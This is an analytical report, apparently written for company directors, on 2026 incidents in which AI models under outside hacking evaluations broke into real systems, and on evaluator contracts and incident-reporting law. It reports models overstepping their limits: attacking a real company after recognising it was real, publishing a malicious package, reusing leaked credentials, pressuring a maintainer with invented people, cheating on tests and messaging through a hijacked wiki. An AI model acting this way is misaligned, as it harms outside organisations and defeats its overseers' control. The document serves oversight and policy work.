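OpenAI's new controls protect machines OpenAI runs. The Anthropic models that entered three organisations' systems in 2026 started from machines run by an outside evaluator, so better sandboxes at Anthropic wouldn't have stopped them. Developers hire evaluators because they lack the time or specialists to build every test themselves, so some of the riskiest tests run on networks the developer may never have examined.

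### Exposure in two directions

Third-party exposure is the risk a developer takes on when another organisation runs its models or holds sensitive material about them. A vendor's mistake can let the developer's model harm outsiders. A vendor can also hold models, credentials or logs that the developer can't see. These could be stolen, and the developer may be unable to find out what its model did.

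The risk from an ordinary supplier is simpler than the risk from an outside evaluator. When a supplier's own product fails, as when Boeing's supplier delivered defective parts, the buyer can inspect what arrives. An evaluator delivers a set of scores, which can be accurate even if the model broke into someone else's database during testing. The developer can't detect this harm by inspecting the scores, and a purchasing department that checks vendors' finances, certificates and quality of work will probably miss it too.

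Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, of the access that developers give outside evaluators to unreleased models. The risks include exploitation by state-sponsored hackers, and Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the study, called them "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised".

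Outside evaluators are gaining more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire see internal material as their work requires, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Closer access improves evaluations, but a board that approves it should know where any copies will be kept.

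Logs can be just as hard to obtain. Casar (2026), the member of Congress who had questioned Anthropic in August, asked in a letter of 2 September whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments, and who was responsible for reading them. He also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its evaluator had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, a question he said Anthropic had not answered. Anthropic may have known the answer and preferred not to tell him, but its directors should be able to get it.

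### The tests that Irregular ran

All three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July involved the evaluation environment of Irregular, an Israeli security company. Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Neither company has publicly explained what it believed the other was doing.

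In the most serious incident, the fictional target of an exercise shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real but continued.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had no prior information about the company, and a list of likely victims drawn up before the test would probably not have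 included it.

In the third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July. On Monday 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. This case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own environment. Ofonagoro confuses the two by listing the Hugging Face attack among the incidents that shared a testing vendor.

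On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an outside company's systems, and it blamed a configuration error by the same firm. Irregular had told Meta about the problem, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report that draws on CNBC. In September, after a newspaper enquired, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test in May. Bloomberg has linked Irregular's tests to incidents at all four developers.

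Anthropic reviewed its tests only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Irregular then told OpenAI and Meta about their cases. No one's routine monitoring of these tests caught anything over a period of at least three months.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the scenario in which a fictional name matched a real company's. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company reach a production database. Irregular normally checks that fictional names don't belong to real companies, but it missed this match because the domain was little known. The instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed within that network. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

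Irregular also explains that such a run is hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do. This is a good explanation for missing a suspicious command but a weaker one for missing the connection, because any traffic to the public internet from a test that should have none is a warning, whatever the model is doing.

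Irregular argues that its customers' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents because they all refer to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The accounts are consistent if the shared issue was the open connection, but several organisations still suffered separate break-ins.

The Record noted that Irregular's post gave no total count of incidents, and quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found "a lot of marketing spin in there". The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular had also declined to tell the outlet whether other clients were affected. Google's case became public later.

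### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, in which AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it had disabled the developers' classifiers.

In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

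The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That is thousands of times the rate Irregular gives for its own simulations. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, and because AISI found that in some of its runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted scope. Still, it suggests that a board should treat an evaluator's request for internet access as a large change in risk.

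AISI hadn't told the agents what they could use the internet for. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and, in its words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The mistake is easy to repeat because a permission that was sensible for last year's model stays in the configuration until somebody removes it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

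AISI responded much faster than the private companies had. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another developer's agent had left in public view. A developer can therefore be exposed to what a competitor's model leaves on a shared evaluator's network or the open internet, even if its own model behaves well in its own tests. OpenAI heard about its model's actions on 3 August, six days after AISI stopped the runs.

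### Who answers for the harm?

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. ImmuniWeb points out that the law does not settle whether the evaluator, the developer or both owe the main legal obligation to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

There is a strong argument that a developer cannot contract away its responsibility. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the affected party did not sign it and may never have heard of the evaluator. The developer chose that evaluator, supplied a model without its classifiers, and benefits from the results. If outsourcing a test removed the developer's responsibility, developers would have a reason to send their most dangerous tests to the firms with the least to lose.

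Under US law, a company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but courts make an exception for work that is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions. A hacking test without safeguards looks like a good candidate for this exception, although a court would have to agree. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sound rule for an engineering review, but it probably shouldn't be read as an admission of liability.

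The objection to making the developer pay whatever happens is that the evaluator controls the network and would have less reason to be careful. The evaluator's staff can see what the machines connect to, test the barriers and shut everything down, all more cheaply than the developer can. A developer that supervises every detail may also end up shaping a test that was meant to be independent of it. Evaluators already face "a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

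When an evaluator reaches a model through the developer's own service, the developer can record every command the model issues and cut the model off, even though the network problems described above remain. Anthropic found its three incidents by reading transcripts, which it could have read soon after each run ended.

The two positions conflict less when the developer's duty to the affected party is separated from the evaluator's duty to the developer. The developer can take full responsibility toward the affected party, then recover from the evaluator whatever share of the loss the evaluator's mistakes caused. The affected party doesn't have to work out which company misconfigured a machine, and the evaluator still pays for failures it could have prevented.

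| Matter | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Decides whether the model may run without them | Uses that version only for the agreed tests |
| Network | Sets the permitted access and demands proof before a run | Builds the barriers, tests them and supplies the proof |
| Instructions | Checks that the prompt matches the real network | Reports any change that would make the prompt untrue |
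| Monitoring | Watches the model's commands | Watches the machines' traffic |
| Stopping | Cuts off the model | Shuts down the machines |
| Harm to outsiders | Answers to them first | Preserves the evidence and repays its share |

This works less well for a public evaluator, because a government body is unlikely to agree to repay a developer's losses. A developer that lets a government body disable the classifiers has to rely mainly on its own monitoring and its power to withdraw the model.

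### Contract terms that a board should see

Directors needn't negotiate with evaluators, but they can ask for a one-page summary of what each contract says on six matters.

The permitted network scope lists what the test machines may connect to. By default, that should be only the model. AISI found "Internet access: yes" too vague, so any exception should specify the destinations and what the agent may do there.

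Proof of isolation is evidence, gathered before each run, that the machines can reach only what the scope allows. A certificate from last year is no use, because staff change configurations between runs. New websites also appear, so Irregular now plans to recheck its fictional names before each run.

Sharing logs helps the two companies reconstruct what happened, because the developer's transcripts show what the model tried to do and the evaluator's network records show where the traffic went. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion piece, calls for every evaluation to leave a "receipt", modelled on the records software teams keep of which version ran, how it was configured and who approved it. The evaluator could then tell a client, months later, which of its runs had used a faulty configuration, provided the evaluator had kept the records long enough. If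 Irregular's contracts had allowed it to delete logs after 60 days, evidence from April could have been gone by the time Anthropic looked.

Notice within hours means that whichever company first suspects a problem tells the other the same day. In July, Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI after hearing from Anthropic, and AISI took six. The contract should start the notice period when either company suspects a problem, since confirmation can take a week. It should also let the evaluator warn every client that used the same environment, without naming the client where the problem appeared, because a confidentiality clause otherwise gives the evaluator a reason to wait.

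The developer and the evaluator each need the right to stop a test without the other's consent. An evaluator that would miss its deadline by stopping has a reason to continue, so the deadline should be extended automatically whenever anyone stops a run for safety. Irregular says it typically completes thousands of simulations or more in 48 to 72 hours. A board might also ask why the deadline is so short. If the developer's release schedule sets it, the developer is partly responsible for whatever the evaluator had no time to check.

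An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses from specified causes, and it is worth only what that company can pay. Suppose a test causes $40 million of losses to outsiders, the developer pays them, and the contract makes the evaluator responsible for 60%, or $24 million. If the evaluator has only $10 million of insurance and $5 million in spare cash, the developer recovers $15 million and bears $25 million, instead of the $16 million it expected under the contract. Directors should therefore review the insurance limit together with the indemnity, and ask whether the policy covers losses from an attack the insured company ran on purpose, even a simulated one.

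### A clause that would have exposed the misunderstanding

A contract could have required Irregular to promise that its machines were offline. By Anthropic's account neither company knew about the connection, so Irregular could have signed that promise honestly and the models would still have reached the internet. A useful clause has to produce a fact that contradicts a mistaken belief. Here is an illustration:

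> Before each run, the evaluator will try to contact three internet addresses from every machine the model can control. The developer will supply the addresses that day and compare the result with the prompt's description of the network. The run may begin only if the two match.

Suppose this clause had been in force in April, and the three addresses had belonged to Anthropic's servers. Irregular's software tries to reach them from the test machine. The requests arrive, so Anthropic knows the machine is online without relying on anyone's report. But according to the prompt, Claude has no internet access. This mismatch prevents the run from starting, and the companies discover their misunderstanding that afternoon, when someone calls Irregular to ask about it.

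The check would take very little time. If it takes ten seconds per run, checking a programme with 5,000 runs would take about 14 hours on one machine, or less than ten minutes on 100 machines working at once.

The clause would not catch everything. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service, a route that a test for direct connections would have missed. In AISI's case, internet access was deliberately enabled, and the prompt didn't say what the agents could use it for. The developer would have to treat that omission as a mismatch, and the clause could say so explicitly.

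### Several developers with one evaluator

Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of the few firms that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models, StartupCafe reports. When several developers rely on the same small firm, one faulty test environment can expose all of them at once. They may also have to share the firm's insurance, because a policy's limit often applies to all claims in a year combined. If four developers claimed for the same fault under a $10 million limit, each might recover $2.5 million.

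Sharing an evaluator also has advantages. The expertise is scarce, and a firm that tests many models can compare them. It can also pass on warnings, as Irregular did when it told OpenAI and Meta about their cases. If each developer had used a different firm, Anthropic's discovery might not have led anyone else to look.

A board could ask how many of its company's hacking tests depend on one evaluator and whether another could take over within a few weeks. Hiring a second firm would limit the damage from a single fault, but it would also give more people access to unreleased models, which increases the risk of theft. It probably makes sense for most developers to keep a second evaluator ready for the tests that decide a release and to accept some dependence on one evaluator for other tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with Irregular. That is defensible if the contracts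 have changed, but neither company has published them.

### Anthropic's halt to external evaluations

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, including those that outside partners ran. The internal tests resumed first. On 31 August the company announced that the external ones had also restarted, after a pause that Reuters reported as "several weeks".

The halt followed a large effort on security. In early April, Anthropic had made hardening its own systems its first priority, ahead of research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The earliest intrusions from Irregular's environment date from the same month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation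 transcripts, after the runs were over. Security programmes tend to start from a list of what the company owns, which leaves out a vendor's test machines.

As part of the restart, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Test machines have no internet access by default, and partners verify this before every evaluation. Prompts state limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", where they used to say that the model had no access. The evaluator also monitors each run live and ends it if the model goes out of scope. A good contract would also cover log retention, indemnity, insurance and what happens to a partner that breaks its commitment. The published version mentions none of these, though Anthropic can withhold its next model from such a partner.

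The release date may not move while outside tests are suspended, so executives could have a finished model and no external results. A halt made for safety could then lead to the release of a less-tested model. Directors should decide beforehand whether such a release must wait for the tests. If it must, halting the tests delays the release, and nobody gains by skipping them.

Outsiders other than evaluators can also run powerful models without their usual protections. Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 without hacking safeguards, and on 31 August it was still developing the equivalent practices for them.

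## Which events must be reported to authorities

A contract can require an evaluator to tell the developer about a problem the same day, but whether the developer must then tell a government depends on how the law defines an incident. The definitions in use in 2026 differ, so the same event can be reportable under one law and not another. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent broke out of a test. California and the EU require companies to report incidents, and New York and Illinois will from 2027, but legislators wrote these rules mostly for much bigger disasters.

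A reportable incident is an event that meets a legal definition and that a company must therefore report to a particular authority, usually by a deadline. Slides from a federal workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Directors need to distinguish between the two because an executive who says the company is in close contact with the government may mean only that it shares information.

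### What each definition covers

| Term and source | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident (US federal information security law) | A threat to information or a computer system, or a breach of law or security policy | One hour, for federal agencies | CISA | None for private companies |
| Control incident and near miss (Key Practices, October 2026) | An agent's significant uninstructed breach of its operator's limits, or a foreseeable or imminent risk of one | None | NIST and the NSA | None, because reporting is voluntary |
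| Critical safety incident (California's SB 53) | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Critical safety incident (New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | In New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
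| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The federal cybersecurity definition comes from the law on federal agencies' own information security, so it doesn't bind a private developer. It covers any event that actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. It also covers any event that breaks, or is about to break, a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. A separate 2022 law directs CISA to require companies in critical infrastructure, such as power suppliers, to report substantial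 attacks within 72 hours. That duty falls on the company attacked, so if a developer's agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it, but the developer might not.

The AI system is the source of a control incident, National Law Review explains, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The definition of a control incident in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set to define a task or keep people in charge. Those limits can be implicit, so an agent's contacting the police can count even if nobody had told it not to. An unauthorised payment would also be enough, because the event need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company.

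An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), the result is not a control incident. TechRadar criticises this exclusion because the victim suffers the same damage. The criticism is fair, though such an attack would normally count as a cybersecurity incident anyway. OpenAI's message board is a harder case, because many agents there acted on notes that other agents had left. The better reading is that these actions were uninstructed too, since a second agent under the same operator is neither the operator nor, ordinarily, an attacker, though a developer might argue that somebody had directed them.

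California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in doing so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

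The act's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The July attack on Hugging Face was the kind of event legislators had in mind, but it caused far less harm than the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer has a duty to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the penalty.

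California's act has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, but accounts written before the legislature amended it can give an earlier date and a different definition of a reportable incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. That definition would have come closer to covering the incidents of 2026 than the final one, which follows California's. The Illinois act also follows California's definition and, according to Fischer and Presta, takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

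The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach that causes none of these harms appears to fall outside the definition. However, non-binding guidelines from the European Commission treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

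The Code of Practice goes further than the act. Its signatories promise an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The act itself doesn't contain the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, and Meta, which is not a signatory, can rely on that narrower text.

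### Five events tested against the definitions

The near miss in this table occurred on 8 May, when an OpenAI agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the company's package service.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | No, according to California officials | Disputed |
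| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | Arguable | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Anthropic's model files practice visa forms on the live site | Arguable | Yes | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agent fails to reach the internet | Arguable | Near miss | No | No |

Only one definition covers all five events, and no one is required to follow it. Every definition that carries a penalty leaves out at least three of them.

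The police tip and the visa forms are arguably cybersecurity incidents because a breach of an acceptable-use policy is enough to meet the definition. The State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems, so the forms didn't endanger its information in the ordinary sense. But the rules of a website that takes applications or tips from the public normally forbid false ones. Likewise, the agent of 8 May endangered nothing outside OpenAI but was probably breaking the company's own rules. A definition this broad works tolerably well for a federal agency's security team, which can sort events by severity, but a legal duty on developers that used it would cover a vast number of trivial breaches.

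Whether California law required a report of the Hugging Face incident is less certain than the table suggests. The agents found a way to cheat on their test and obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool, and the test was not designed to provoke deception. Somebody could argue that they had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The argument is weakest on the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in at a company that hosts AI models is thin evidence of one. The false tip was closer to being reportable in California than it appears. If officers had acted on it and injured even one person, that might have been enough to require a report, because the rule on loss of control has no minimum number of victims.

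The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't explicitly require the harm to occur in Europe, but a regulator in Brussels would find it hard to prioritize a breach of an Australian website, as in the Medicare case.

The federal document also uses "near miss" more narrowly than everyday speech does. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and a maintainer refused it. This was probably a full control incident because the model had already deceived a real person outside its task, although in everyday speech it would be a near miss, since no damage followed. A developer that classifies events by damage will undercount control incidents.

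### When the deadline starts

Deadlines matter less than they seem to, because they start when the company discovers an incident. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face's passwords among the agents' files on 20 July. If all these laws had been in force and had covered the attack on Hugging Face, New York's deadline, counted from that day, would have fallen on 23 July, the Code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, so a formal report sent the same day would have met all three.

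In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines, because it waited about a month after discovery before it told the Australian government. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, according to TechRadar, and none of the deadlines would have started before then. Every one of these laws therefore gives a company more time to report an incident if it monitors its tests poorly. Directors who want to know how well reporting works should ask for the time from event to detection and the time from detection to report.

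The board should also settle who decides whether an event is reportable. Someone outside the testing team is the better choice, preferably with a lawyer's help. That person should write down the reasons whenever they decide an event isn't reportable. This record takes little effort to keep and protects the company if a regulator later disagrees. Directors can also use it to see how often the company relies on narrow definitions.

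### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same attack in November under other laws. A developer can be sued over an event it had no duty to report, so a board can infer little about the developer's overall legal risk from a low risk of a reporting penalty.

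JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had told EU officials about their separate cases. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, judged the companies' documents insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed on 14 October that it had sent requests for information to developers but did not name them.

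The timing of the requests is unclear, and there may have been two rounds. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office issued its first formal requests on 29 August, four weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Those requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, the same topics Virkkunen listed in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission contacted both firms in October about the incidents themselves.

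A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to open proceedings within the month, or else in January. Several outlets, and Fischer and Presta, say an investigation is already under way, which is premature if "investigation" means formal proceedings. The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty when Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* described the case in October, and Bloomberg's later account mentions no finding of a breach and no penalty.

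Even so, a developer can be fined for answering the requests incompletely or misleadingly, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, even if the original event wasn't reportable. If the answers don't satisfy the AI Office, it can evaluate the models itself. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A director should therefore ask who checks the company's replies to regulators against the logs.

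The central dispute is whether the AI Act applies to these events. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over a failed hacking test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during the test phase but do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

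The official's argument has a gap because the exemption depends on the kind of activity. The act treats a real-world test as a planned trial, and an escape does not obviously turn a laboratory test into one. OpenAI also never intended to sell the research model that did most of the damage. However, the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from the models' development as well as their sale and use. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the July tests, is a commercial product, so the exemption for models not yet on the market fits it badly.

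Bloomberg's sources mention a narrower theory, that the incidents show the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This theory seems stronger because the Commission wouldn't need to prove that a break-in was a serious incident. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption, and a court may have to decide whether it applies.

OpenAI also filed a report on an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry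 has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models. That is largely true in the United States, but it is a weaker excuse in the EU, where OpenAI has signed a code with deadlines. The company could still argue that taking over an abandoned wiki is not a serious breach.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. Within days, after Anthropic's visa applications became known, the Force told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The Force described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but the report relayed in UA.News' *US requires AI companies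 to report incidents* specified no sanctions or means of checking compliance.

White House task force officials have spoken as if AI developers had a legal duty to report incidents, though a task force statement does not create one by itself. On 12 October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said that developers must notify the government when problems arise and pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" as a headline phrase from the task force's first meeting on 15 October. But in an interview on 17 October, its head, Jay Clayton, said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls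 New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and another vice chair, was given the job of designing a reporting process. On 4 November he promised an overview of the federal laws that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On 23 November a think tank's newsletter still described the overview as planned, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael spoke of progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, but none of the accounts of that meeting gives a threshold, deadline or form for reporting.

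Officials at the same meeting urged agencies to be more lenient for 12 months with companies that report incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says the relief was meant for AI companies, but CNA describes relief for critical infrastructure providers and Newsroom America for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. A developer shouldn't count on this relief until the government publishes details.

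The Force's recommendations are due in early February 2027, 120 days after its creation. Until then, an American developer that wants to satisfy the White House can use the voluntary channel in the Key Practices. After making any reports the law requires, it can send NIST and the NSA an account of a control incident or near miss, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. The definitions of these events may also change, as NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and may add a part on unintended actions by AI, but has set no deadline, according to MeriTalk.

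### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's policy brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, starts from the observation that the public learned of the summer's incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators. No reporting law brought any of them to light. The brief makes seven recommendations to legislators in the EU and the American states:

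1. Make near misses reportable. OpenAI would then have had to consider reporting the attempt of 8 May, two months before the attack.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's form already asks whether an incident involved internal use, so this would change most in the EU, where it would settle the argument about the research exemption.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
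4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that investigators can tell whose agent did something. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know who was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. A report is hard to check if the logs behind it no longer exist.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal use of what a company reports.
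7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry hears the lessons. One faulty test at Irregular affected several developers, who learned of it one after another.

The first two together would change the most. Between 8 May and 7 July, OpenAI had several events that would probably have counted as near misses or control incidents, but no existing law required it to report them. An authority that heard about them might have asked why the tests were continuing. It might also have done nothing, since OpenAI's own responders recognised the problem on 27 June and still let the test run. A report helps only if the recipient has the expertise to understand it and the power to act. GovAI's last recommendation addresses part of this, but an authority also needs engineers.

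### The case against wider reporting

Critics of wide reporting can argue that regulators would receive too many reports. If regulators received all of the tens of thousands of incidents that Mills reported, they might miss the few that mattered, and companies that feared penalties would report even more to be safe.

Reading a large number of incident reports would take fewer staff than it might seem. If developers sent 30,000 reports a year and each took an hour to read, about 17 analysts working 1,800 hours a year could read them all. NASA's confidential scheme for reporting aviation errors and close calls receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Finding analysts who understand AI agents would be harder than handling the volume. A better design would require individual reports only for serious events and monthly totals for the rest. As Hoefer argues, near misses can reveal what nearly fails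 repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident, and totals are often enough to show such a pattern.

A more serious objection is that the thresholds are vague. The federal definition of a control incident depends heavily on the words "significant" and "implicit". Agents in training often break small rules, and two honest companies could count these violations very differently. The company that counted more strictly would then look more dangerous. A vague definition does little harm in voluntary guidance, but it is a poor basis for fining a company.

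California's $1 billion threshold avoids this problem but covers none of these incidents. A clearer middle course would be to require a report whenever an agent, without instructions, acts on a system that neither the developer nor its evaluator controls. An engineer can check that from the logs. Under this rule, the first four events in the table above would be reportable, and the failed attempt of 8 May would be counted in the monthly total. The rule would still need an exception for ordinary permitted browsing, and dangers that stay inside the company, such as a model that deceives its developer, would need separate rules.

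A useful incident report explains which safeguard failed and how, which would interest a hacker or a competitor. Hoefer notes that the report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. The records behind it may also contain a victim's data. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop identified a tension between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

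Keeping incident reports confidential addresses much of the concern that they could expose sensitive information. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, and a developer can send a short report first and show investigators the technical material later. Confidential files can leak, however, and a court may still obtain the underlying records from the company. The concern is strongest when a company must provide full technical detail at once, and much weaker when it must only say within a few days that something happened, whom it affected and whether it has stopped.

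Developers also complain, with some reason, about duplicate reporting. From January 2027, a large enough incident could require reports to three states and the EU, with deadlines of 72 hours, 15 days and anything from 2 to 15 days. The White House's task force has called for clearer and less duplicative rules. California's act already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own reporting rule, so such a standard could replace at least one of these reports. Until one exists, a developer can prepare a single factual account by the shortest deadline that might apply and send it to all of these authorities.

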